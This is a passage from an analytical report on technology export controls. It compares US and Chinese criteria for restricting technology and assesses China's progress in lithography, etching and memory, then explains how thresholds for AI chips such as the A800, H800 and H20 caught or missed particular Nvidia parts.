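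Gates wanted "higher walls" around fewer, more critical items, much like what Sullivan later called a "small yard" with a "high fence". The items most worth protecting were the "crown jewels" of American military technology, especially those that no foreign company or government could duplicate. Abramson's *Gates Outlines Export Control Overhaul* traces parts of the plan to a 2009 National Academy of Sciences study, whose committee Gates had co-chaired until he became defense secretary.

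The criteria followed within months. The White House's *President Obama Announces First Steps Toward Implementation of New U.S. Export Control*, a release from December 2010, sorts controlled items into three tiers:

- The highest tier is for items that give the United States a critical military or intelligence advantage and come almost exclusively from the United States. Weapons of mass destruction belong here too. Exporters would generally need a licence for every destination.
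- The middle tier is for items that give a substantial advantage and come almost exclusively from the United States' partners and allies. Many of these could go to allied countries without individual licences.
- The lowest tier is for items that give a significant advantage but are more widely available. Exporters would need a licence for some destinations only.

When officials tried the new criteria on tanks and military vehicles, they kept only about 26 per cent of what the State Department had licensed in that category the year before. The rest would move to the Commerce Department's more flexible rules, and much of it might need no licence.

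The tiers improved on the Bucy questions by taking other suppliers into account. But they combine military value and availability into a single ranking, as if items with more military value always had fewer suppliers. A Dutch lithography machine might give a critical advantage, but it comes from an ally, which points to the middle tier. An item of critical value that many countries sell has no obvious tier. Wolf, a Commerce Department official, described the aim more loosely in the same year, saying that international controls should concentrate on items that come almost exclusively from the United States and its partners, or that give them a profound advantage. Requiring only one of these conditions helps with such cases but makes it easier to lengthen the list again.

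The tiers also measure what an item does for the United States rather than what its absence would do to a rival. Officials could move an item to a lower tier as it grew less sensitive, but the criteria gave them no way to estimate when that would happen. They also had little record to learn from. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative* (2017) lists as a known weakness of the system that it had no systematic way to evaluate how effective controls were.

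### How officials assess foreign availability

Putting an item in the right tier depends on knowing who else can supply it. The Export Administration Regulations set a factual test with four parts: there must be a source outside the United States, its product must be of comparable quality, the target country must be able to get it, and the quantity must be large enough to make the American control ineffective. A laboratory prototype fails on access and quantity, and a cheap version that breaks down after a month fails on quality.

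During the Cold War, American manufacturers could ask the Commerce Department to investigate whether a controlled product had "foreign availability", meaning that buyers could get it from foreign suppliers. If it did, the government had to take the matter up with its allies. Tech Monitor describes a case from the early 1990s in which the department proposed raising the threshold for controlled computers from 12.5 million to 67 million theoretical operations a second. For the countries that CoCom still restricted, Washington would first try to persuade the other members to accept the change. If they could not agree within four months, American law required Washington to raise the threshold alone.

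The National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* calls the procedure "seriously flawed". The subpanel thought officials should first consider whether anyone could control a product at all, because trying to restrict uncontrollable products hurt American companies, wasted government effort and made other controls less credible.

Even a well-run assessment covers only the companies selling today, so it can miss one that would enter the market a year after the Americans left. Comparable quality is also hard to judge because it depends on the buyer. A Chinese machine tool may be good enough for a car-parts maker but useless to a company machining turbine blades.

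### The 2018 Act and "force multipliers"

Availability is harder still to judge for a technology that hardly anyone sells yet. Congress tried to address such technologies early in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which directs the president to run a continuing process to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Officials must consider three factors: how far other countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and how effectively a control would limit its spread abroad.

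Damage to American innovation became a formal factor in the choice for the first time. The factors often conflict. When a technology is at an early stage, few foreigners have it, which favours a control, but its American developers may still be looking for customers and collaborators, so a control could harm them most at that stage. The Act sets no weights or thresholds, so two officials could apply it in good faith and disagree about almost any item on the list.

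BIS was slow to produce a list. In November 2018 it asked for comments on 45 sample technologies in 14 broad categories, including AI and biotechnology, and got 246 responses. In *Unfinished Business*, a staff paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Emma Rafaelof (2021) found that BIS had finished neither the emerging nor the foundational list by June 2021. The first 24 items it labelled as emerging concerned chemical weapons, pathogens and related equipment. They came from continuing talks with other governments and bore little relation to the 45 samples. BIS had not yet defined foundational technologies. The advisory committee meant to help first met in May 2020, almost two years after the law passed.

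The delay also affected the screening of foreign investment, because the committee responsible uses the same lists to decide which deals companies must report. BIS later stopped trying to separate emerging from foundational technologies and began adding items in small batches. In August 2022 it imposed controls on four items under the Act, including two materials for high-power chips and software for designing a new kind of transistor. The Wassenaar countries had already agreed to restrict all four.

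Meanwhile BIS was putting far more effort into naming companies. It added more than 800 Chinese organisations to the Entity List and a related watch list between 1997 and the early 2020s, over 80 per cent of them from 2018 onwards. Rafaelof argues that listing a company works well against a particular bad actor, but that controlling a technology is better for addressing a broad risk.

In his September 2022 speech, Sullivan used a much simpler test, which was whether progress in a technology speeds up progress elsewhere. He singled out three families of technology as "force multipliers" on that basis: computing (including chips, quantum technology and AI), biotechnology, and clean energy.

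This test explains well why a chip matters more than a tunnel-boring machine. It would leave out some items with obvious military uses, such as the equipment for quieter submarine propellers, because they do little for the rest of the economy. It can also select technologies in which the United States has no leverage. Clean energy is on Sullivan's list, but the United States depends on China for battery cells and solar power, so refusing to sell them to China would achieve nothing. The test may be a sensible guide to what a country should invest in, but it covers only the first step in deciding what to restrict.

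### Dallas's objection to market share

Analysts who consider more than strategic value usually look at market share. They conclude that Washington has leverage if American companies sell nearly all of a product and nobody else makes a good one. Mark Dallas, in *Rethinking Export Controls*, warns that some of the chokepoints they find this way are a "mirage".

Dallas argues that a large market share gives leverage only if the product sits in a linear supply chain whose final product China needs to achieve its aims. In such a chain, losing one link stops everything after it. Many advanced industries are more like networks, in which companies develop products together, build on shared standards and use open-source software that nobody can withdraw. A company that loses one partner may be able to redesign its product or achieve the same goal another way.

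Even where the chain is fairly linear, equal market shares can give unequal leverage. Dallas compares Huawei, which used American software to design chips, with SMIC, which used American machines to make chips. American companies or technology accounted for more than 90 per cent of the software market, and American companies had a similar share, around 90 per cent, of the market for several kinds of deposition machine, which lay thin films of material on a wafer.

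Huawei's suppliers could cut off its software at once because it came on short licences, with updates sent remotely. SMIC's machines were already installed in its factories. Their suppliers could refuse to service them or sell more, but they couldn't take them back, and SMIC's engineers went on learning to make finer chips with what they had. Huawei's revenue fell by 29 per cent in 2021, while SMIC's quarterly revenue rose from 5.8 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2019 to 13 billion in the third quarter of 2022, helped by Chinese customers who could no longer buy abroad.

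Those figures don't isolate the effect Dallas has in mind. BIS put SMIC on the Entity List only in December 2020, more than a year into the period, and a worldwide chip shortage was raising sales across the industry. Huawei had lost its foreign chip manufacturers as well as its software, so its fall in revenue had more than one cause. Even without the revenue figures, the underlying point is still sound, because a supplier can let a software licence lapse but no longer controls a machine it has already delivered.

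Dallas would have officials look at how a supplier delivers its product, whether the buyer ends up owning it, who maintains it, how closely the two companies' engineers work together, and how much each company has invested in the relationship. They would also look for dependence that runs mainly one way, because the ties most worth cutting are the ones the target cannot replace. For example, an app store needs developers as a group but can lose any one of them, while a developer who loses access to the store may have no business left.

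Dallas presents lists of controlled products as a habit left over from the Cold War. Bucy's task force was already trying to move away from such lists in 1976, when it ranked joint ventures and training above product sales. The lists have lasted partly because a licensing officer can measure a chip's total processing performance (TPP), whereas "close cooperation between engineers" is hard to define in a regulation. BIS has nonetheless written some controls on relationships, such as its October 2022 requirement that American citizens get a licence before helping certain Chinese plants.

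### Three Chinese tests

The Chinese researchers who listed 63 technologies that their own country might restrict had studied the American system and borrowed from it. Their paper, published in March 2026, proposes that a technology should have to pass three tests, which Trivium China's *China is rethinking its industrial technology export controls* explains in detail:

- Necessity: the technology is strategically important to China, and China leads the world in it.
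- Feasibility: it is mature enough for officials to control, and foreign buyers cannot easily get it elsewhere.
- Impact: a restriction would not cost China more than its rivals in lost innovation, jobs or trade.

On paper, these three tests are stricter than anything the United States has used. A technology must pass all three, whereas officials applying the 2018 Act only have to consider its factors. The impact test also counts jobs and trade, which the Act's factors leave out. The necessity test is met only if China leads in the technology, which avoids the mistake of restricting something merely because it is important.

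The trial run was less strict. The Star reported that the researchers combined existing technology lists, patent analysis and several rounds of expert review. For advanced materials, they sorted more than 215,000 patent records with machine-learning software. The resulting list of 63 technologies includes satellite quantum encryption, electromagnetic catapults, perovskite solar cells and "lifelike robots". Trivium notes that the researchers lacked the time and data to assess the impact of a restriction or whether buyers could find substitutes. They therefore left out half of the second test and all of the third. China seems to be strong in the 63 technologies, but it may have leverage in rather few of them.

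The proposal's official weight is unclear. Its first author, Xianke Peng, calls it an academic exploration that the government has not adopted. Trivium thinks such research would not appear unless the leadership wanted options, and expects it to inform policy at the highest levels. The proposal concerns China's catalogue of restricted civilian technologies, which dates from 2001 and protects industrial advantages. China's rare earth controls fall under a separate law, and officials choose those targets by how much other countries need them.

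### Five questions in order

Put together, the tests cover most of what a government needs to know, but none of them covers all of it.

| Test | Strategic value | Dependence | Time to replace | Enforceability | Cost to the controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bucy Report, 1976 | Yes | Partly, through the buyer's own practice | Yes, through rates of advance | Yes | Barely |
| White House tiers, 2010 | Yes, in three grades | Yes, by who else supplies it | No | No | No |
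| Export Control Reform Act, 2018 | Yes | Partly, through development abroad | No | Yes | Partly, through US development |
| "Force multipliers", 2022 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Chinese proposal, 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly, through maturity | Yes |

The column headings make a workable sequence of questions:

1. What could China do with the item that it could not do without it?
2. Does China depend on the United States and its allies for it, or can it get something good enough at home or from a third country?
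3. How long would a replacement take, counting the time that factories need to adopt it?
4. Could officials enforce the control, given how companies sell, deliver and maintain the item?
5. What would the control cost the United States and its allies?

Asking the questions in this order avoids unnecessary work, such as estimating replacement times for an item that China could do without, or designing enforcement for one that it can buy in Brazil. Cost comes last because the acceptable amount depends on the earlier answers. A government might accept heavy losses to delay a critical capability by five years, but almost none to delay it by six months. If an item does poorly on the second or third question, it may contain a component that does better and could be restricted instead.

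Personal computers in the late 1980s are an example of an item that failed the criteria for restriction. When selling to the Soviet bloc, US companies faced restrictions on machines comparable to IBM's AT, a 16-bit desktop introduced in 1984.

Desktop computers narrowly meet the criterion of strategic value. Bucy's task force had warned that a country could use commercial computers for military design and management, and that even ordinary use gave Soviet specialists valuable experience. A desktop was less useful in these ways than a mainframe, but useful enough to justify asking the second question.

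The computers clearly fail two criteria, because the Soviet bloc could buy similar machines from other countries and was already making its own. The Commerce Department determined that suppliers in 11 countries offered similar machines, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989). Physics Today reported that Soviet-bloc buyers had obtained computers made in Taiwan, India, Brazil and China, none of which belonged to CoCom. Factories in Hungary and Czechoslovakia were already assembling AT-compatible machines. Michael Liikala, a regional director in the department's export bureau, said "it's silly to recommend against U.S. sales to Eastern Europe" if the East Bloc was making the computers itself.

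An official could have rejected the restrictions on the second question alone, but the other two also count against them. Enforcement would have required tracing small, cheap goods that shops sold to the public. American manufacturers bore the cost, and complained that the restrictions put them at a disadvantage while foreign competitors filled the orders.

Commerce Secretary Robert Mosbacher lifted the controls in July 1989, over the public objections of Defense Secretary Dick Cheney. Time reported that companies could now ship computers ten times as powerful as before without special approval, but that strict controls remained on top models such as the Macintosh II and IBM computers with Intel's 80386 processor. Intel had licensed the AT's processor to several other chipmakers but kept the 80386 largely to itself. The strict controls therefore remained where there were fewer suppliers,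 whether or not officials intended this.

In August 1987, *U.S. Mulls Easing 16-Bit Computer Export Controls* (Lachica, 1987) reported that the Commerce Department was already surveying the world supply of 16-bit machines, and quoted a Pentagon official who saw a "consensus" that the technology had matured. The decision to ease controls took almost two more years. Weeks after it came, the department had to relax controls again, on laptops and a somewhat better IBM desktop, because countries outside CoCom were freely exporting equivalents of those too, according to Tech Insider's *U.S. Adds Laptop Computers to Listing Of Products That Can Be Sold*. To deal with such delays, the National Academies subpanel suggested "sunset" provisions, under which controls on certain classes of computer would lapse automatically after a set number of years unless an agency appealed to keep them.

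## Which leverage points remain in chipmaking equipment?

Chinese chip factories can now buy much of their etching and deposition equipment from Chinese companies. They still depend on foreign companies for most of their inspection equipment and nearly all of their advanced lithography equipment. The dependence is greatest in extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, where China has at best a prototype. Chinese-made machines often contain foreign parts, and the foreign machines already in China need maintenance. Parts and maintenance may therefore remain leverage points even after China can build whole machines.

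### Why restrict the machine rather than the chip?

A ban on selling advanced chips to China works only while China cannot make them itself. McGuire (2025) told a House subcommittee in *Protecting the Foundation* that equipment controls were therefore the basis for all the others. McGuire helped develop US export controls at the White House and the State Department, and so has some stake in their success.

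Machines are also easier to control than chips. Five companies sell 80 to 85 per cent of the world's chipmaking equipment: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. An AI chip fits in a suitcase, whereas an EUV machine has over 100,000 parts and takes three Boeing 747s to ship. Some of these machines are "keystone" equipment in the Bucy Report's sense, because a factory cannot make advanced chips without them.

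The main drawback of restricting machines is delay, because factories keep the machines they already have and buyers who expect a ban can stockpile. Chinese companies bought 15 to 20 immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines a year in 2021 and 2022, but 90 in 2024, about 70 per cent of ASML's worldwide sales of that type. Machines also have broader uses than AI chips. The same immersion machine can print a data-centre processor or a chip for a car, so a ban on it hurts many buyers with no military relevance.

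### Design, etching and inspection

Making a chip starts with design software, which engineers use to lay out billions of transistors and check that the circuit will work. The main suppliers are Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, which is German-owned but does much of its work in the United States. Chinese companies such as Empyrean sell software for parts of the design process.

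Chip-design software is easy to cut off but also easy to copy. According to American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), an essay on China's chip industry, Huawei's design arm HiSilicon probably has one major supplier's full source code. If so, its engineers could keep using and adapting that product after the licence lapsed. But some claims of domestic replacements have been unfounded. In October 2025 SiCarrier, a Shenzhen toolmaker with close ties to Huawei, promoted new design software that turned out to be for circuit boards rather than chips.

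The factory then builds the chip on a silicon wafer, layer by layer. A deposition machine lays down a thin film, sometimes one layer of atoms at a time. A lithography machine prints a pattern on a light-sensitive coating over the film, and an etching machine uses ionised gas to cut the pattern into the film. Other machines clean and inspect the wafer before the next layer. An advanced chip goes through this cycle dozens of times.

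Chinese companies have made the most progress in etching and deposition, where the leading foreign suppliers are Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) cites figures from China's semiconductor industry association showing that domestic machines made up more than 40 per cent of Chinese factories' purchases in these categories in 2025. The domestic share across all equipment was 35 per cent, up from about 10 per cent three years earlier. Naura, which makes both kinds of machine, became the world's fifth-largest toolmaker by sales. Its rival AMEC had more than 5,000 etching chambers installed by the end of 2024.

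These shares cover factories of every kind, including the many that make older chips, so they don't show that a Chinese etching machine can replace an American one for the finest features. McGuire put the five big foreign companies' share of the market for advanced etching and deposition tools at 100%. That looks too high if, as American Affairs reports, Naura's machines are already central to production at China's most advanced plants. Purchase shares will also become a worse guide to quality, because since late 2025 Chinese officials have typically rejected proposals for new factories that would use less than half domestic equipment, though they are more lenient with advanced plants.

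Inspection equipment is proving harder to replace. These machines use electron beams and X-rays to find defects and measure structures far smaller than a virus. KLA leads the market, and Chinese companies supplied 25 per cent of the inspection equipment China bought in 2025. A factory with poor inspection takes longer to find out why its chips fail, which slows improvement at every other step.

### Lithography

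China is furthest behind in lithography. Domestic companies supplied 18 per cent of Chinese lithography purchases in 2025, mostly machines for older chips and for packaging. The most advanced machine that Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), the established Chinese maker, sells in quantity is for 90-nanometre chips.

DUV machines do most of the printing on every modern chip. The best of them, immersion machines, hold a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which lets them print finer patterns. ASML sells about 130 immersion machines a year and has an estimated 98.7 per cent of the market, far ahead of Nikon of Japan.

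In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion DUV machines. Reuters identified the company as Aishengna, which has taken in engineers from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to Huawei. Aishengna plans to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The machines need more testing and are far from matching ASML's, according to The Standard's *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026), which carried the Reuters story.

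Even if Aishengna builds all 20 in 2027, it would need four and a half years at that rate to match the number China bought from ASML in 2024. Each machine would probably also be less capable. The Financial Times compared Yuliangsheng's earlier version with an ASML model from 2008. ASML's current flagship handles 330 wafers an hour and lines up successive patterns to within 2.5 nanometres, while Aishengna has published neither figure.

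The Chinese machine also depends on foreign parts. Many critical components come from Japan, and late deliveries have limited production in 2026. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), which summarises a Financial Times investigation, reports that the lenses are German. Their maker, Zeiss, says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, so it is unclear how they got into a Chinese machine. The same investigation found that Huawei is funding lithography suppliers and pressing chip factories to try their machines. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, told the newspaper that the work requires thousands of vendors and customers to coordinate.

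EUV machines are even harder to build, and only ASML makes them. Each one fires a laser 50,000 times a second at droplets of molten tin, which turn into plasma and give off light with a wavelength of about 13.5 nanometres. Glass absorbs this light, so the machine guides it with mirrors in a vacuum. If a mirror were the size of the Earth, its largest flaw would be less than two centimetres high. The Dutch government has kept these machines out of China since 2019, at Washington's request.

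Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secure laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced EUV light. By August 2026 it had not exposed a wafer. Chinese groups are working on several light sources, and a group in Harbin has reached about 100 watts, compared with about 600 in ASML's production machines. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) described another light source, from the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex, that is three to five years from mass production. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reported that Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October that China was developing its own EUV lithography.

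Besides a bright enough light, Chinese engineers need near-perfect mirrors, suitable light-sensitive coatings and almost flawless masks, the plates that carry the pattern. Making the masks takes another specialised machine, an electron-beam mask writer. The leading suppliers are IMS Nanofabrication, which Intel owns, and NuFlare of Japan, and no Chinese company is known to make a comparable machine. Even if China finished its EUV machine, it might still be unable to supply it with masks.

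Forecasts for Chinese EUV differ by a decade. Beijing wants working chips by 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic. In December 2024 ASML's chief executive said China was 10 to 15 years behind, which points to the mid or late 2030s. ASML has a commercial interest in that later date. Chinese media reported in 2025 that Huawei would mass-produce EUV machines in 2026, but no primary source confirmed it.

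| Step | Main foreign suppliers | Chinese alternative in 2026 | Chinese share of domestic purchases | When China might replace it | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | Empyrean, for parts of the job | Under 10% of R&D software (about 2021) | Unclear | Rhodium Group; American Affairs |
| EUV lithography | ASML | A prototype | None | 2028 to the late 2030s | Tom's Hardware; McGuire |
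| Immersion DUV lithography | ASML, Nikon | Aishengna, about five machines | 18% of all lithography (2025), mostly simpler types | Not before 2027, and later in volume | Tom's Hardware; The Standard |
| Etching and deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Naura, AMEC | Over 40% (2025) | Under way, but unclear for the finest features | Tom's Hardware; American Affairs |
| Inspection | KLA | SiCarrier and others | 25% (2025) | Unclear | Tom's Hardware; McGuire |
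| Optics and other parts | Zeiss, and US and Japanese companies | Domestic lasers and wafer stages, in testing | Unclear | Varies by part | Stanciuc; American Affairs |

### Multipatterning

Without EUV, Chinese factories make 7-nanometre chips by multipatterning. An immersion machine cannot print lines whose centres are less than about 76 nanometres apart in one pass, so multipatterning builds up a single layer in several passes to fit the lines closer together.

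In the simplest version, the factory exposes and etches the layer two or more times, and each new mask puts its lines in the gaps left by the last. Another version, self-aligned patterning, needs fewer exposures. The factory prints one set of lines, coats them with a thin film, then removes the lines and all the film except what is on their sides. Each original line leaves two thinner ones, so the spacing falls from 76 nanometres to 38. A second round reduces it to 19.

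The closest wires in SMIC's newest process, N+3, are 32.5 nanometres apart, according to a teardown of one chip for the research firm SemiAnalysis (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026, *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*). That spacing is just too fine for one round of patterning, so SMIC uses two on its tightest layers.

The extra passes take up machine time, and each one can introduce defects. The patterns must also line up almost perfectly. Tom's Hardware warned that yield, the share of chips that work, can collapse suddenly in the wiring layers once alignment errors grow too large. On paper, Aishengna's machine can reach 7 nanometres by multipatterning, but only if it places each pattern accurately enough, which is hard to judge without the missing alignment figure.

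Multipatterning also weakens lithography controls by shifting work to other machines. Self-aligned multipatterning replaces exposures with deposition and etching, where Chinese toolmakers are strongest.

SMIC has got further with the technique than one might expect without EUV. It was shipping its first 7-nanometre chips by 2022, and TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified N+3, the third generation, in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* (2026) gives N+3's density as about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 108 million for N6, a process from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC that uses some EUV.

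The Kirin 9030 does worse on performance and power use than on density. It performs about as well as leading phone processors from three years earlier and uses considerably more power than current ones. SemiAnalysis thinks SMIC could approach the density of TSMC's 5-nanometre process in its next generation, still without EUV.

A dense phone chip also doesn't show that SMIC can make large AI chips in quantity. Larger chips are more likely to contain a defect, and fewer fit on a wafer. An American Affairs essay cites a calculation that 100,000 wafers, with 30 working chips on each, would give three million AI chips. But the essay also reports that fewer than ten of the roughly 60 Huawei Ascend AI chips on each wafer work. At nine per wafer, the total would be 900,000.

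Demand far exceeds what SMIC can supply. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, described manufacturing as a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design. James (2026) reported in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that SMIC's plants ran at 93.7 per cent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, when quarterly revenue first passed $3 billion. Revenue rose to $3.19 billion in the third quarter.

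These sales figures are weak evidence about the most advanced production lines. SMIC's co-chief executive attributed the faster growth to AI-related chips such as power, specialty memory and controller chips, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times. Factories generally make these chips on older equipment.

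### What happened when American engineers left SMIC

The October 2022 rule tested how much SMIC depended on American maintenance. Chipmaking machines need constant adjustment and replacement parts, and the rule made American toolmakers stop all on-site and remote support at China's advanced plants. The Biden administration wanted to degrade existing production as well as prevent new production, and many analysts expected the rule to cripple SMIC's advanced lines.

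In 2018 Washington cut off Fujian Jinhua, a young memory-chip company, and it nearly went out of business. SMIC, by contrast, kept its lines running and moved on to its N+3 process. It appears to have enough ASML machines to make about 70,000 advanced wafers a month at two Shanghai plants. The first plant probably reached its full capacity of 35,000 a month in 2025, according to American Affairs.

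McGuire's explanation is that Dutch and Japanese companies stayed in China. Their governments largely do not restrict servicing, and the companies' engineers have continued to work at SMIC and Huawei plants. Between 2022 and 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese customers that American companies could not supply, while their total revenue from China grew by half. American Affairs gives more credit to Chinese toolmakers, whose etching, deposition, cleaning and inspection machines replaced American ones.

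The experience of the memory-chip maker YMTC offers some support for the second explanation. YMTC also lost American equipment and servicing in 2022, and has managed with machines from AMEC and Naura. Its third factory will reportedly use only domestic equipment. But memory is somewhat easier to make than advanced processors, and no Chinese company has shown that it can take over maintenance of the ASML machines that SMIC relies on.

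The test showed that American servicing was not a leverage point on its own, but allied servicing has not been tested. McGuire believes China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML, and the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would ban that servicing at the leading Chinese chipmakers. Chinese factories are already preparing by hiring independent engineers and buying parts on the grey market. A complete withdrawal would probably reduce SMIC's output, but its production lines might decline over months or years rather than stop.

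The controls may have held SMIC back even though it survived. By McGuire's count, China was two generations behind the leading manufacturers in 2019 and three in 2025. SMIC improved, but its competitors, which had EUV, improved faster.

### Why parts may outlast whole machines

Manufacturers often learn to assemble a machine well before they can make its hardest components, as China did when it built tunnel-boring machines with imported bearings. The same may happen in lithography. Even if Aishengna sold a domestic scanner to every factory in China, it could still need lenses from Germany and components from Japan.

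Access to parts already limits what China can build, but the United States controls only some of those parts. It has put most Chinese toolmakers on the Entity List, which blocks them from buying American components. The United States and Japan are the two largest suppliers of subsystems such as vacuum pumps and power generators, and toolmakers often design their machines to work with subsystems from either country. Japan restricts only parts specially designed for machines it already controls, so a Chinese company that loses its American supplier can often switch to a Japanese one.

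Some parts are much better targets for export controls than others. The projection lens for an immersion machine is a good one because few companies can make it and it has hardly any other use. Vacuum pumps have many makers and many ordinary buyers, so a control on them would be expensive to enforce and easy to get around. Parts are also easier to smuggle than whole machines because they are smaller. Chinese suppliers are working on replacements for several parts, including lasers and wafer stages for DUV machines, though claims about how much of the new scanner is domestic are hard to check and depend on what one counts.

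### High-bandwidth memory

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds it data. Manufacturers make HBM by stacking memory chips and connecting them with vertical wires. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States supply almost all of it. The United States restricted sales of advanced HBM to China in December 2024, and a month later CXMT, China's largest memory maker, lost access to American equipment.

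CXMT has nonetheless advanced quickly. American Affairs expected it to make mostly older generations in 2026, with a limited start on HBM3. In August, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported small quantities of HBM3E, the generation after HBM3. In October, *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that CXMT would begin limited production within two months.

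According to the same report, this is still a long way from replacing imports because only 20 to 30 per cent of CXMT's HBM3E works, compared with around 70 per cent at SK Hynix. In tests, it performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. Stacking makes high yields difficult because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each of eight layers had a 90 per cent chance of being sound, only 43 per cent of stacks would work. Tom's Hardware warned early in 2026 that assembly could limit Chinese supply even if the memory chips were good enough.

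No Chinese company was making high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume by late November, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei is shipping HBM under its own name but has not said who makes it. It also had a stockpile of older Korean memory, and other Chinese companies have bought HBM through unofficial channels at several times the normal price. In September, four Chinese AI chip companies, including Huawei, raised their prices by 20 to 50 per cent as memory costs rose. This suggests that China's HBM shortage is real, though a worldwide memory shortage has contributed to it.

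### Optimists and sceptics

American Affairs presents the most optimistic view of Chinese toolmaking. It argues that the American strategy of targeting chokepoints has already failed, because it gave Chinese toolmakers customers and production experience they could not have won themselves. By 2028, half of the equipment in every new Chinese factory could be domestic. In the best case, Huawei's network of companies would make small numbers of chips with EUV in 2027.

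McGuire is sceptical, arguing that these are the most complicated machines ever put into production and the hardest for China to copy. In 2025 McGuire estimated that a factory with only Chinese equipment could probably make nothing better than a 90-nanometre chip. In March 2026 SMIC's co-founder and the heads of YMTC, Naura and Empyrean called China's equipment industry "small, fragmented, and weak", though they were arguing for consolidation and so had a reason to stress its weaknesses.

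The optimists have the stronger case on etching, deposition and memory. McGuire used a domestic share of 14 per cent for all equipment, but that figure was from 2023, and the share had reached 35 per cent by 2025. CXMT has also moved faster than even American Affairs expected. The sceptics still have the stronger case on lithography. A few immersion machines with German lenses do not replace 90 a year from ASML, and a prototype that had not exposed a wafer by August 2026 is unlikely to be making chips in 2027. There is less evidence on EUV because Huawei and the government keep the main project secret, and the light source that Langdao Silex showed in October may not be China's best.

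Tom's Hardware proposes three results to watch for. The most important would be wafers made on an Aishengna machine at a working factory, with speed and yield published. The others are delivery of close to 20 machines in 2027 and a first wafer from the Shenzhen EUV prototype before 2028.

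## Should controls cover AI chips, remote computing or the models themselves?

Advanced AI chips are the best of these targets. China cannot make enough of them, and nobody can copy a chip the way they copy a file. But controlling chips alone leaves gaps. Nvidia redesigned its products to fall just outside the limits, Chinese chipmakers could buy foreign memory for their own processors, and Chinese companies could rent restricted chips in other countries. The US government responded with new chip limits in 2023, a control on memory in 2024 and one on remote computing in November 2026. It also added the most powerful AI models to its control list in January 2025. Four months later it announced that it would not enforce that rule, and it has since removed the models from the list.

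### The chips built to fit the 2022 rule

The October 2022 rule required a licence to send China any chip that had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training AI models, met both conditions. It performs 624 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 624 × 8, or 4,992, and its links carry exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

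Link speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange partial results. If the links are slow, the chips spend much of their time waiting. But a chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement just by slowing the links. Within about a month it was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the A100's full computing power and links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. It later did the same with the H100, which has a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the rule's threshold. Chinese companies could legally buy the slowed version, the H800, until late 2023.

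The Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in 2024. To cope with the slow links between chips, its engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, about 15 per cent, for communication. The restriction also took up a good deal of engineering time, but DeepSeek still trained a competitive model.

### Density

BIS (2023) closed this gap with a rule that took effect in November 2023. It dropped the condition on links and added a measure of density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip now came under the controls in any of three cases:

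- a TPP of at least 4,800
- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2

Density matters because a buyer could otherwise get the same computing power in smaller pieces. Suppose Nvidia had cut the A100 in half. Each half would have a TPP of 2,496, well under the 4,800 threshold, but its density would still be about 6, so it would still need a licence. Quarter-size chips, with a TPP of 1,248 each, would not need one. But the buyer would have to connect four times as many chips, which wastes power and slows training.

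Nvidia's rated figures show what each rule caught:

| Chip | Eight-bit operations a second (trillions) | TPP | TPP per mm² | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Caught | Caught |
| A800 | 624 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Missed | Caught |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Caught | Caught |
| H800 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Missed | Caught |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Missed | Missed |

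Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. Its TPP is 32 points below the 2,400 threshold, and its density is just under 3.2, the level at which the rule would have restricted it even with a TPP below 2,400. It has only 15 per cent of the H100's computing power, so on this measure the rule worked much better than its predecessor.

### Memory

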